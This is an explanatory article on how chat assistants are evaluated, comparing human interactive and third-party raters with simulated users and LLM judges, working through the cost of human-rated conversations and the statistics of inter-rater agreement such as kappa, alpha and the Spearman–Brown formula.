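# Human raters and simulated users in the evaluation of chat assistants: cost and reliability

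## Who talks to the assistant and who scores it

A chat assistant is a program, now almost always running on a large language model, that helps people through conversation. Developers evaluate an assistant by collecting conversations with it and scoring them, which helps them choose between versions or decide whether to release it. For decades, people talked to the assistants and scored the conversations. Language models can now do both, but how far their results can replace those from people is an open research question.

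Suppose a team has two versions of a maths tutor and can ship only one. Version A explains each step of a solution as it goes, while Version B first asks the student what they would try. To choose, the team needs someone to play the student and work through problems with each tutor, and someone to judge how well the tutor did. These are separate jobs, and a person or a language model can do either. Together they produce a rated conversation, which is one complete exchange of several turns plus its score or scores.

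### Four ways to divide the work

In the oldest arrangement, the same person talks to the assistant and then scores the conversation. Such a person is called an interactive rater. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement in *SimulatorArena* to evaluate maths tutors much like the team's. They hired participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant picked a problem from a bank of 1,000, worked on it with one of nine language models, rated the interaction from 1 to 10 and submitted a final answer. Interactive raters are usually crowdworkers, but Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, discuss two alternatives, trained experts and the ordinary users of a released product. Experts are harder to recruit. Ordinary users have their own reasons for talking to the assistant, which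 hired participants do not, but experiments with them are hard to set up and hard for other groups to repeat.

A team can also have a model do the talking and people do the scoring. The model is then a simulated user, a language model instructed or trained to play the person. *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for debating systems that worked this way. Llama 3.1 defended a claim, each entrant's system argued the other side, and human assessors scored the debates, which the organisers also scored automatically. The assessors were third-party raters, meaning they judged conversations they had not taken part in. Smith and colleagues warn that this may be harder than judging one's own. A third-party rater of the maths tutor can check whether an explanation was correct but has to guess whether the student was confused.

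In the reverse arrangement, people talk to the assistant and a language model scores it. Dou and colleagues gave the conversations they had already collected to five language models and compared the models' scores with the participants' own. A language model used this way is an automated rater, called an "LLM judge" in much of the literature. This arrangement suits a team that has many conversations with real students but no ratings for them.

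Finally, models can both talk to the assistant and score it. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) tested a car manufacturer's prototype with DeepSeek-V3 as the driver and GPT-5-Mini as the judge. Ordinary program code can also do some or all of the scoring, as in τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers deal with a service agent. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to pick out the relevant evidence from the assistant's last reply and fixed rules to turn that evidence into a pass or a fail. A team can run such tests overnight, as often as it likes, but the simulated users have never needed help with a real problem, such as a maths question they were stuck on.

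For that reason, a simulated user needs more than an instruction to act like a student. Dou and colleagues point out that the user and the assistant must hold different information, because an assistant that already knew everything could finish the task without a conversation. The simulated user often gets its information from a user profile, which describes what the user knows, what they prefer and how they write. A profile for testing the tutor might describe a student who handles fractions well, struggles with logarithms and sends short messages without capital letters.

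### Why a fixed list of prompts falls short

Sending the same ten prewritten student messages to both tutors would be simpler, and it works for single questions, but it soon fails in a conversation because each message after the first responds to something the tutor has said. Suppose the third message is "why did you divide by 3?" Version A did divide by 3, but version B asked the student for a first idea and has not divided by anything, so the message makes no sense and any score for B's reply is meaningless. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken assistants, calls this problem "conversation drift".

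That benchmark avoids drift by supplying both sides of the earlier conversation and scoring only the assistant's reply to the final message. Every assistant starts from the same point, so the comparison is reproducible, but each one is continuing a conversation whose earlier replies it didn't write. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, object that such a test measures Q(c | H), the quality of candidate c given a history H, while the developer wants to know how c does in conversations where it wrote the earlier replies itself. They took five real conversations with role-playing chatbots, kept the user's messages, and rewrote the chatbot's earlier lines to be better or worse. The same four systems scored higher after the improved lines and lower after the degraded ones. The test was small and used a language model as the judge, but the effect is plausible, since a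 tutor can more easily give a good fourth explanation when the first three were clear.

Replaying only the user's side of a conversation does not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues paired assistants that had passed a scenario with assistants that had failed it. When they fed one assistant the user messages recorded with the other, the verdict on it often moved towards the other's. The verdict rarely changed when they fed an assistant the user messages from its own earlier run. This is evidence that user messages depend partly on the assistant they answer. The experiment does not show whether the simulated user in the original conversations behaved like a person.

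Some faults are also invisible in any single reply. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, give the example of a chatbot that answered "you're weird" with "i'm sorry". That reply is fine by itself, but in live conversation the bot apologised over and over. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a related gap in logs from real users. The logs record what people said to the old assistant, but not what they would have said if it had asked a clarifying question instead. The team with the two tutors needs that missing information, because version B differs by asking questions.

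### Scores, comparisons and errors

Whoever gives the score, it can be absolute or pairwise. An absolute score rates one conversation by itself, as when a student gives version A a 7 out of 10. A pairwise comparison judges which of two assistants did better, as when a teacher reads one conversation with each tutor and picks version B. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) showed raters two whole conversations side by side, with the users' lines in grey so that raters would attend to the assistants. They preferred this to absolute scores because raters use number scales differently, and because the first system a rater sees affects the scores they give later ones. The drawback of pairwise comparison is that many assistants make many pairs, and each new assistant has to be compared with the existing ones.

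Ratings also differ in how much of the conversation they cover. The student might give a thumbs down to one confusing hint, which is a rating per turn, or give the whole session an 8 at the end, which is a rating per conversation. Smith and colleagues note that ratings per turn draw attention to small differences. They also note that a conversation can be better or worse than the sum of its replies, and that a rater looking back may give extra weight to its beginning and end. They describe a hybrid in which the rater sees a reply from each of two assistants at every turn, picks one, and continues from there. Neither assistant would have had the resulting conversation alone, so the borrowed-history problem applies here to a small extent.

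Every one of these measurements contains two kinds of error. Bias is systematic error, which does not shrink as the team collects more conversations: if simulated students are more patient than real ones, a long-winded tutor will look too good after ten conversations and equally so after ten thousand. Variance is random error, which does shrink: if this week's twenty students happen to be strong at algebra, next week's probably will not be. For an average over n independent conversations, where single scores have a standard deviation of σ and the method has a bias of b, the expected squared error is

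b² + σ²/n

If σ is 2 points on a ten-point scale, the random error is typically about 0.2 points after 100 conversations and 0.1 after 400, but a bias of half a point does not shrink. Choosing between people and models is largely a trade-off between these two errors, because simulated conversations increase n cheaply but may add a bias b that nobody has measured.

Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different raters score the same conversation. Researchers usually correct it for chance, since two raters who each pass nine in ten conversations at random will still agree most of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. With 80% power to detect a half-point difference, the team would detect a true half-point advantage for version B in four out of five studies. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between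 results from simulated users and those from real people. For example, version B might win with simulated students but lose with real ones.

### What the evaluation is meant to estimate

Asking whether a tutor is good can mean asking at least three things: which version is better, how often a version succeeds, or how students feel about using it. A student may enjoy a tutor and still hand in a wrong answer, so Dou and colleagues assess the quality of the interaction separately from that of the outcome.

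The success of a dialogue can be defined in more than one way. In *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues had people phone a restaurant-information service with an assigned task and counted successful calls in three ways: by asking the caller, by checking the call against the assigned task, and by checking it against what the caller had actually requested. If the task includes finding out a postcode and the caller forgets to ask for it, the system fails the check against the assigned task even though all its answers were appropriate. An older framework, *PARADISE*, uses a regression to predict a user's satisfaction from task success and from drawbacks of the dialogue, such as repetitions.

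It matters what the team is estimating, because the same bias can distort one estimate and not another. If a simulated student rates every tutor half a point too high, the estimate of how students feel about version A is wrong by half a point, but the comparison between A and B is still correct because the error cancels when the team subtracts one average from the other. This works only if the error is equal for both versions. A simulated student who cheerfully answers every question makes the version that asks questions look better than it is, which could make the ranking wrong.

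### From hand-written rules to language models

According to Gohsen and colleagues, researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, used simulations to evaluate their systems as early as the 1960s, and by the 1970s some were simulating users' queries. In conversation, simulation became established with the telephone systems that booked flights and found restaurants. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young trace the use of statistical user models for evaluation to a 1997 proposal by Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini. The proposed model was in effect a table of probabilities, P(a_u | a_s), for the user's next action a_u given the system's last action a_s. Each of its answers is plausible on its own, but the model doesn't keep track of the user's goal, so the goal can change in the middle of a call.

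*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal might be to find a central bar that serves beer and get its name, address and phone number. The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with the most urgent on top. In the paper's sample dialogue, the system mishears, proposes a wine bar and asks about price. The simulator puts "cheap" on the stack and a correction above it, so the simulated user insists on beer first and mentions the price a turn later. Developers could set the probabilities by hand and trace every move the simulated user made. But the simulated user could talk only about what the rules covered, and later versions that learned from recorded dialogues still tended to follow a fixed workflow.

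Simulation appealed to researchers partly because real callers were hard to recruit. In the Cambridge group's earlier trials, students and university employees each made at least 20 supervised calls in a laboratory. Jurčíček and colleagues moved the work to paid crowdworkers around 2011. Workers called a toll-free number, and at the end of the call the system gave them a code that unlocked the feedback form, so nobody could rate a system without talking to it. By 2019, researchers working on open-ended chat were also having bots talk to themselves, with people or a formula scoring the transcripts.

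Large language models began playing the user and scoring the assistant at about the same time. *ChatChecker* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which they write the user's messages, and *SEQUOR* (2026) credits MT-Bench, from the same year, with a two-turn test that language models score without a reference answer. At first, simulated users relied on prompts alone. But models trained as helpful assistants make odd users, and *MUSE* (2026) describes a shift towards training simulators on messages written by people. Zhu and colleagues train a separate simulator for each of five volunteers, using that volunteer's own chats. There is still no settled way to check whether any of these simulators is realistic. TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search technology, accepted a track on user simulation for 2026 that is meant to produce common methods for doing so.

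## What a conversation rated by a person costs

A team can pay people to talk to its assistant instead of relying on simulated users. Their pay is easy to calculate, but it can be little more than half of the total cost. The rest goes to the recruitment platform, work that turns out to be unusable, and preparation, which costs about the same for fifty conversations as for five thousand.

### From hourly pay to the cost of a conversation

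Suppose the team with the two maths tutors hires adults at $15 an hour. Each spends 20 minutes working on a problem with a tutor and 4 minutes reading the instructions and scoring, so the pay for one rated conversation is 0.4 hours × $15, or $6.00.

Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, adds a fee to what the participants earn. According to its page *What is your pricing?*, the fee is 42.857% for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. If the team works for a company, its $6.00 becomes $8.57.

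Some of these conversations will be useless. A participant may send three one-word messages, or give the tutor a 10 without reading its replies. If the team keeps 90% of the conversations it pays for, it has to buy 1.11 for every one it keeps, which raises the cost per kept conversation to $9.52. Prolific does not charge for participants who give up or run out of time, so these losses come only from finished submissions.

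Someone also has to build the chat page, write the instructions, run pilots and screen participants. If that costs $1,000 and the team ends up with 200 usable conversations, it adds $5.00 to each, for a total of $14.52. In general,

C = w · t · (1 + f) / q + F / N

where C is the cost of a usable rated conversation, w is the hourly pay, t is the time in hours spent talking and scoring, f is the platform's fee as a fraction of pay, q is the share of conversations that pass the quality checks, F is the fixed cost and N is the number of usable conversations. The formula leaves out the cost of running the assistant, which the team pays whoever does the talking.

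The first term is the price of one more conversation, while the second shrinks as the study grows. With 1,000 usable conversations instead of 200, the average cost per conversation falls from $14.52 to $10.52. A team that has already paid for its pilots should budget $952 for another hundred conversations, not $1,452.

Lower hourly pay reduces the cost, but Prolific recommends at least $12 an hour and allows nothing below $8. At $8, the first term would be $5.08. Prolific also argues that fair pay leads to better data, which is plausible, though its fee rises with the pay.

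### Where SimulatorArena's $10,000 went

SimulatorArena is a good test of the formula because it reports both the pay per conversation and the total spent. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations from 107 workers on Mechanical Turk. Of these, 450 were maths tutoring sessions, and in the other 459 a worker wrote an email, a story or a blog post with an assistant's help. The pay was meant to come to about $20 an hour and covered work besides chatting, such as answering at least six questions about what a document should contain before writing it.

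Dou and colleagues, who compare people with simulators, put the human cost at $5.33 per tutoring conversation and $6.50 per document. At those rates, their study would have cost about $5,400, but they report a total of around $10,000, or $11 per conversation. A budget based on the two lower figures would therefore cover only about half the cost of repeating the study.

The paper's appendix explains most of the gap. It gives the pay for a tutoring task as $7.50, not $5.33. The higher figure fits the rest of the study better, because the conversations took more than 20 minutes on average, and at $20 an hour, $7.50 pays for 22.5 minutes while $5.33 pays for only 16. The appendix also states that the total includes pilots, bonuses and Amazon's commission. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* lists that commission as 20% of pay and bonuses.

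Rejected work may account for some of the money too. Dou and colleagues released the tasks in batches, used GPT-4o to look for poor submissions, and then had the first author go through the rest. They removed work that fell short and barred about 6% of the workers. If those workers produced 6% of the conversations and received their pay, the budget looks roughly like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
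| Pay for 450 tutoring conversations at $7.50 | $3,375 |
| Pay for 459 document conversations at $6.50 | $2,984 |
| Pay for rejected work, if it was 6% of the total | $406 |
| Amazon's 20% commission on this pay | $1,353 |
| Remainder: pilots, bonuses and other charges | $1,882 |
| Total | $10,000 |

The last two items are the least certain. Amazon charged an extra 20% of pay for any task that ten or more workers could take. If that applied here, the remainder would fall to about $530. Either way, each additional conversation cost around $9 or $10, and the rest of the $11 went mainly to pilots and bonuses.

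The $10,000 appears to leave out the researchers' own time. They revised the interface over several rounds of pilots, and the first author's review alone would have taken 45 hours at three minutes a conversation. At $40 an hour, the review would add $2 to the cost of each conversation.

Which conversations are usable also depends on the purpose of the study. Dou and colleagues dropped 23 of the tutoring conversations because they ended after a single turn, usually when the tutor gave away the solution immediately. That made sense for a study of simulated users, and it raises the cost to $11.29 per remaining conversation. A team choosing between tutors should keep such conversations, because giving away the answer is a failure it wants to count.

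Nobody can repeat the study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026). On Prolific, with the same pay and remainder, each conversation would cost a university about $12.00 and a company about $12.70.

Students can be much cheaper. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), 46 undergraduates chatted with four chatbots and scored each conversation on eight qualities. They received a $5 gift card for every six conversations, or about 83 cents per conversation. At the target pay of $10 an hour, that allows five minutes to hold and score a conversation of about 30 messages. A SimulatorArena tutoring conversation had about half as many messages but took over four times as long, presumably because the worker had to think about a maths problem between messages. The number of messages is a poor guide to cost, so timing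 a few pilot conversations would give a team a better basis for its budget.

### Paying people to score finished conversations

Rating an existing conversation takes much less time than holding one. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), raters on Prolific read film recommendation dialogues and answered 18 questions about each. A batch of ten dialogues took about 23 minutes and paid £3.75. One of the ten was deliberately poor, to catch careless raters, so each of the nine useful ratings cost about £0.42, or 56 cents at the £9 to $12 rate Prolific uses for its recommended pay.

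Müller and colleagues wanted at least five ratings of every dialogue, which brings the pay to £2.08 per dialogue. They also removed 7 of their 124 raters. If those seven kept their pay and Prolific charged its academic fee, the 200 dialogues cost £620, or £3.10 each (about $4.10). That is about 50% more than the £2.08 in pay, and it excludes any fixed costs.

The dialogues cost nothing because they came from an existing collection in which people recommended films to each other. A team with a new tutor has no such collection, so it would have to pay someone to talk to the tutor and then pay the third-party raters. The person who held the conversation could have scored it in a few more minutes. Third-party rating saves money mainly when the conversations come from the logs of a released product or from simulated users.

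The price also depends on how closely the raters have to read. Finch and colleagues tried four ways of scoring the same 400 student conversations, with professional annotators who earned about $20 an hour. One of the four was their own method, ABC-Eval, in which raters go through the chatbot's messages and mark whether each one shows particular behaviours, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user. The median times translate into pay as follows:

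| What the raters did | Minutes per dialogue | Pay at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the whole dialogue on eight qualities | 2.8 | $0.93 |
| Compared two dialogues on the same qualities | 4.4 | $1.47 |
| Marked behaviours in each message (ABC-Eval) | 15.2 | $5.07 |
| Scored each message on the eight qualities | 19.9 | $6.63 |

ABC-Eval costs over five times as much as an overall score, but it counts specific faults, so developers can see what to repair. If the team only has to choose which tutor to ship, it may not need that much detail.

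Close reading also requires training. Before each kind of marking in ABC-Eval, raters worked through three practice conversations with feedback and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the third. In *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support assistants, raters had two hours of training with 20 practice dialogues. Each then earned $25 an hour for about ten hours of scoring 50 dialogues and checking 50 separate replies for invented facts. If training was paid at the same rate, it cost $50 per rater, or $1 per dialogue scored.

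Training is a fixed cost per rater, so the total grows with the number of raters. At $50 per rater, training costs $500 if ten people score 50 dialogues each, but $100 if two people score 250 each. Hiring more people finishes the work sooner and makes the result less dependent on any one person's taste, but it raises the average cost per rating.

### Physicians and lawyers

An ordinary participant can report whether a medical chat assistant was clear and polite, but may not notice that it recommended the wrong dose. The team needs an expert to catch that kind of error, and expert pay varies widely. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, offered US physicians $130 to $180 an hour in a job listing titled *Medical Expert*.

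Rates in other countries can be far lower. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, physicians received about 860,000 yen for some 80 hours of writing and reviewing test cases, or about $72 an hour at 150 yen to the dollar. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, physicians earned 5 taka for a rating that took about a minute. That is 300 taka (roughly $2.50) an hour, which is 87% of the hourly equivalent of a government physician's entry-level pay in Bangladesh. For lawyers, *DLawBench* (2026), a test of assistants in legal consultations, reports a rate of $40 to $60 an hour for expert validation.

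The plan for *JHealthBench-L* allowed each reviewer 15 minutes per case. If an expert needs as long to read and score one conversation, the pay is:

| Expert | Hourly pay | Pay for a 15-minute rating |
|---|---|---|
| US physician (Mercor) | $130–180 | $33–45 |
| Physician in Japan (*JHealthBench-L*) | about $72 | $18 |
| Legal expert (*DLawBench*) | $40–60 | $10–15 |
| Physician in Bangladesh (*BanTMedQA*) | about $2.50 | $0.60 |

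The cheapest row does not suit every product. A physician in Dhaka may be the best judge of advice given in Bangla to patients there but not know which drugs a clinic in Ohio can prescribe. For a US product, a single physician's score realistically costs $33 to $45 before fees.

The physician can score a conversation that someone else held. At $180 an hour, the top of Mercor's range, a physician who did both jobs in the 22.5 minutes of a SimulatorArena tutoring task would earn $67.50. If a crowdworker plays the patient for $7.50 and the physician only reads and scores, the total pay falls to $52.50. Adding a fee at the rate Prolific charges companies brings this to $75 for one conversation with one expert score. A second physician to check the first would raise it to about $139.

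Narrower questions reduce the price further. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, gave ten physicians short written cases and asked for three yes-or-no decisions on each: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. If a case took one minute, it would cost $3 even at $180 an hour, which may help explain how 7,356 such annotations were affordable. But a long conversation in which the assistant slowly talks a patient out of seeing a doctor takes longer to read than one of these cases.

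### Delay, rare groups and distress

Apart from the expense, the most common burden of human evaluation is delay. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), three graduate students with a background in psychology scored emotional-support dialogues over two weeks. They earned 35 yuan an hour, around $5, so the wait probably mattered more than the wages. Before the formal scoring, they practised on 50 dialogues until their scores agreed to a set level. Practice of this kind has no fixed length, which makes it hard to promise a release date.

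Assistants change in the time it takes to collect human ratings. The nine models that people rated in SimulatorArena date from 2024 or earlier. When Dou and colleagues published in 2025, newer models such as GPT-5 were available, but they tested these only with simulated users. Part of that delay came from doing and writing up the research, but a company that updates its assistant monthly has the same problem whenever a round of ratings takes several weeks.

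For some products, the delay between conversations is part of what the team has to measure, so paying participants more can't shorten the study. *MemUse* (2026) tested how well assistants use what they remember from earlier conversations, so its participants had to come back for at least an hour a month over four months. Each received 12,000 yen, about $80.

Finding suitable participants can cost more than paying them for a conversation. Prolific lets researchers filter participants at no extra charge by the characteristics it has on file, but anyone who needs a different characteristic has to write a screening survey and pay even those who fail it. If the tutor is for adults returning to school after ten years away, and one in twenty participants qualifies, a two-minute survey at $12 an hour costs 40 cents per person, or $8 for each suitable student. That is more than the $6 the student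 then earns for a conversation, although the team can spread the $8 over several conversations if the student is willing. CloudResearch, which sold a recruitment toolkit for Mechanical Turk, instead charged more for older adults because fewer of them used such platforms.

Researchers often settle for the people they can get. SimulatorArena required workers to have completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, and Dou and colleagues chose harder maths problems to keep adults interested. These experienced online workers may have little in common with a 14-year-old who dislikes fractions. Recruiting real pupils would mean going through schools and parents, which would add to the fixed cost and the delay.

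Talking to an unreleased assistant can also be unpleasant. Finch and colleagues worried that their chatbots might insult the students, so they first tested every bot extensively by hand and ran a pilot in their own laboratory. Offensive replies were very rare. Because they planned to publish the conversations, they told students to leave out or invent personal details, and afterwards checked all 400 conversations for sensitive information. In *BanTMedQA*, physicians could skip any question that made them uncomfortable, or leave at any time and still be paid for the work they had done. Such protections take staff time and leave some items unrated, so they raise F and lower q in the formula.

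Some conversations are too dangerous to pay people to have. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to users with psychosis, mania or depression, including users who want the chatbot to confirm a delusion or approve a risky plan. Language models played the users, because it would be unethical to recruit people with these conditions and let a chatbot make them worse. Clinicians scored some of the conversations, which exposed them to disturbing text but put no patient at risk.

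## How far human raters agree

A $10 rating is one person's opinion, and another person might have scored the same conversation quite differently. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several people rate the same conversations and comparing their scores.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two teachers read the same 100 sessions with a maths tutor and mark each one good or bad. Each teacher calls 80 sessions good, and they give the same verdict on 76. That sounds respectable, but two teachers who handed out the same number of "goods" at random would agree on about 68. Both would say "good" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "bad" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is

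κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

Here p_o is how often the two teachers actually agreed (76%), and p_e is how often their verdicts would have matched at random (68%). Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. These teachers covered a quarter of the distance between the two.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare events. If two raters search 1,000 messages for insults and each flags 20, with only 5 in common, they agree on 97% of the messages. Their kappa is only 0.23, which better describes how well they agree on what is an insult.

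Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and to scales such as 1 to 5, and it can be calculated even when some ratings are missing. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations rather than from differences between raters or random noise. By the conventions Müller and colleagues cite, an intraclass correlation below 0.50 is poor and one above 0.75 is good, while an alpha above 0.67 supports tentative conclusions.

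A team can raise reliability by averaging several people's scores. If a single rating has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k ratings:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If the correlation between individual raters is r = 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68 for the average of five raters and 0.81 for the average of ten. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If all five raters favor long answers, averaging their scores does not reduce that bias.

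### Eighteen questions about the same dialogues

In the film recommendation study by Müller and colleagues, third-party raters agreed on some questions but not others. The raters were crowdworkers who imagined themselves as the person looking for a film and answered 18 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The results cover 1,053 evaluations of 200 dialogues, four to eight for each dialogue. The table gives the estimated reliability of one rating and of the mean of about five ratings.

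| Quality | One rating | Mean of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy; satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Understanding of the user | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Ease of use; trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Attentiveness | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Adaptability | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Intention to use | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Transparency; intention to purchase | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Response quality; user control; novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 |
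| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Adequacy of the interaction | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Raters agreed most about whether the recommendations were good and least about whether the recommender seemed warm or human. Even with five raters, no quality reached a reliability of 0.75. By the Spearman–Brown formula, satisfaction would need seven raters per dialogue to reach that level, and humanness would need 22.

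The low figure for humanness may be due as much to the dialogues as to the raters. Both speakers in every dialogue were people, so the recommenders probably differed little in how human they seemed. When conversations barely differ on a quality, even small disagreements among raters outweigh the differences, which lowers reliability. Raters comparing a stiff chatbot with a fluent one might agree much better.

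A simpler statistical model, which did not estimate each rater's strictness separately, gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 questions. Müller and colleagues attribute this to some raters being consistently stricter than others. Strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their formula for the figures in the table also counts it as error. Krippendorff's alpha, which they also calculated, ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, close to the figures in the single-rating column. The zeros may come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

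The 18 questions also produced far fewer than 18 separate judgments. Raters who were satisfied with a dialogue tended to trust the recommender and say they would use it again. Accuracy scores correlated with scores for ease of use, usefulness and three other qualities. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the answers to specific questions. For the team with the two tutors, a high score for "accuracy" may therefore show only that the rater liked the tutor. Müller and colleagues recommend asking about a few stable qualities, such as satisfaction and usefulness, and averaging several raters' scores.

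Agreement between third-party raters is also not evidence that they are right. The study compared raters with one another, not with the people who had been looking for a film, so all five raters could agree that someone sounded satisfied when that person was only being polite.

### Specific faults and overall scores

One way to reduce the halo effect is to ask raters about things they can point to, like the behaviours they mark in ABC-Eval. To test whether this improves agreement, Finch and colleagues had a second person score 100 of their 400 student conversations by each method, or 50 pairs for the pairwise comparisons. Most of the behaviour labels had a higher alpha than most of the overall scores, the scores per message and the comparisons.

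ABC-Eval raters had less room for personal taste because they answered questions like "Did the chatbot contradict itself?" rather than "How consistent was it, from 1 to 5?" The practice conversations they had to pass may also have helped them agree. Reading one message at a time does not explain their higher agreement, since raters who scored every message from 1 to 5 did not reach it. Insults and unintelligible messages were so rare that the agreement on them is uncertain.

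Agreement also depends on how many questions a rater has to keep in mind. In the first pilot of ABC-Eval, students looked for four to nine behaviours at once and reached an alpha of only 0.18. They complained that it was too much to keep track of. Finch and colleagues then split the work into tasks with one to four behaviours each, and alpha rose to 0.49. The second group contained more graduate students, but alpha also rose among graduate students alone, from 0.39 to 0.50. These pilots used no more than six dialogues each, so the exact figures mean little.

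Finch and colleagues also checked how well each measure predicted the quality scores given by the students who had held the conversations. The behaviour labels had some predictive value, and for emotional understanding, relevance and consistency they generally predicted the students' judgements better than the corresponding scores or comparisons did. Even so, Finch and colleagues suggest that an overall score may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality.

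### Same assistant, different conversation

These figures all come from raters who read the same text. Raters who chat with the assistant themselves each judge a different conversation, so their disagreements are harder to interpret.

In SimulatorArena, some pairs of people happened to work on the same maths problem or document topic with the same assistant. Dou and colleagues found 186 such pairs for documents and 34 for maths:

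| | Documents (186 pairs) | Maths (34 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the interaction different scores | 78.5% | 85.3% |
| Differed by more than one point out of ten | 41.9% | 55.9% |

The first row understates how far the raters agree, because two people with much the same opinion can easily choose a 7 and an 8. In 58% of the document pairs, the scores were at most one point apart.

The two people in each pair had different experiences. In 12 of the 34 maths pairs, one person ended up with the correct answer and the other did not. Perhaps the tutor explained the problem better to one of them, or perhaps one knew more algebra to begin with. Either way, a 9 from one and a 5 from the other could both be accurate. Dou and colleagues treat the differences in ratings as evidence that users' experiences vary. That is probably part of the explanation, but a strict rater and a generous rater would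 also give different scores after identical sessions.

The team could distinguish between these explanations by asking several third-party raters to read both transcripts. If these raters also preferred the first session, the conversations probably differed in quality. If they saw no difference, the gap probably came from the participants, although a rater can miss confusion that a student never put into words.

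Another option is to compare each participant's scores with that person's own average, which removes differences in strictness. Before comparing people with simulated users, Dou and colleagues rescaled the scores so that each participant had the same mean and spread. But this can also remove real differences between tutors, because a participant who happened to meet only weak tutors gets the same average as one who met only strong tutors.

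Whether a disagreement is an error depends first on what the raters were asked. If two raters disagree about whether the tutor divided correctly, at least one is wrong, but if only one finds its hints patronising, both may be right about how the hints would affect them. Suppose ten students give version B a 9 and ten give it a 4. A team that reported only the average of 6.5 would miss the split, which is the most useful result, especially if one group turned out to be confident students and the other beginners.

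When raters disagree, it helps to check whether anything predicts the disagreement. If beginners consistently give one version of a chat tutor low scores, the disagreement contains information about whom that version suits. If the same student gives the same transcript a 9 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday, most of the disagreement is noise.

### Agreement that comes from the form

Raters can also agree because the rating form pushed them towards the same answer. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested this with 77 crowdworkers, who rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence using any number they liked. Some of the workers also saw a reference reply that already had a score of 100. The researchers suspected the score would act as an anchor, a first number that pulls later estimates towards it.

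When both questions appeared on the same screen, the anchor raised the average rating from 58.92 to 72.94. It also raised the intraclass correlation, from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence. Someone who looked only at agreement would conclude that the form with the anchor was better.

The anchor may have improved the ratings in one respect, because a reference reply gives everyone the same idea of what 100 means. The experiment cannot separate this benefit from a pull towards the number, since workers saw either both the reply and its score or neither. Repeating it with a score of 50 on the same reply would help to separate the two. The anchor's effect was also less consistent when each question had its own screen, where it raised agreement on coherence from 0.15 to 0.73 but slightly lowered agreement on readability.

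In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's suggested labels shifted their own labels towards them. Models graded against the resulting labels appeared to perform better. A team that shows its raters an automated score to save time is therefore likely to get human scores that agree with it.

### Crowdworkers and experts

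Crowdworkers' ratings can be useful even when agreement is low, because individual quirks largely cancel out over hundreds of votes. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) had workers choose between two chatbots' replies to the same message or short conversation. Kappa was only 0.1 to 0.5, partly because the instructions were vague, but the votes still showed statistically significant differences between many of the chatbots.

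A few bad raters can still decide a close comparison. Lee and colleagues were puzzled when Blender, one of the strongest chatbots, lost by 2% to a basic model. They read the replies and found that 54 of about 600 votes were for a clearly worse answer. All 54 came from seven people, whose votes on average agreed with other people's less often than chance would predict. Lee and colleagues concluded that the result did not hold. They may well be right, but they looked for bad votes because they distrusted the result, and a similar search might have found bad votes in Blender's favour elsewhere. It is safer to set the rules for excluding raters before seeing the results.

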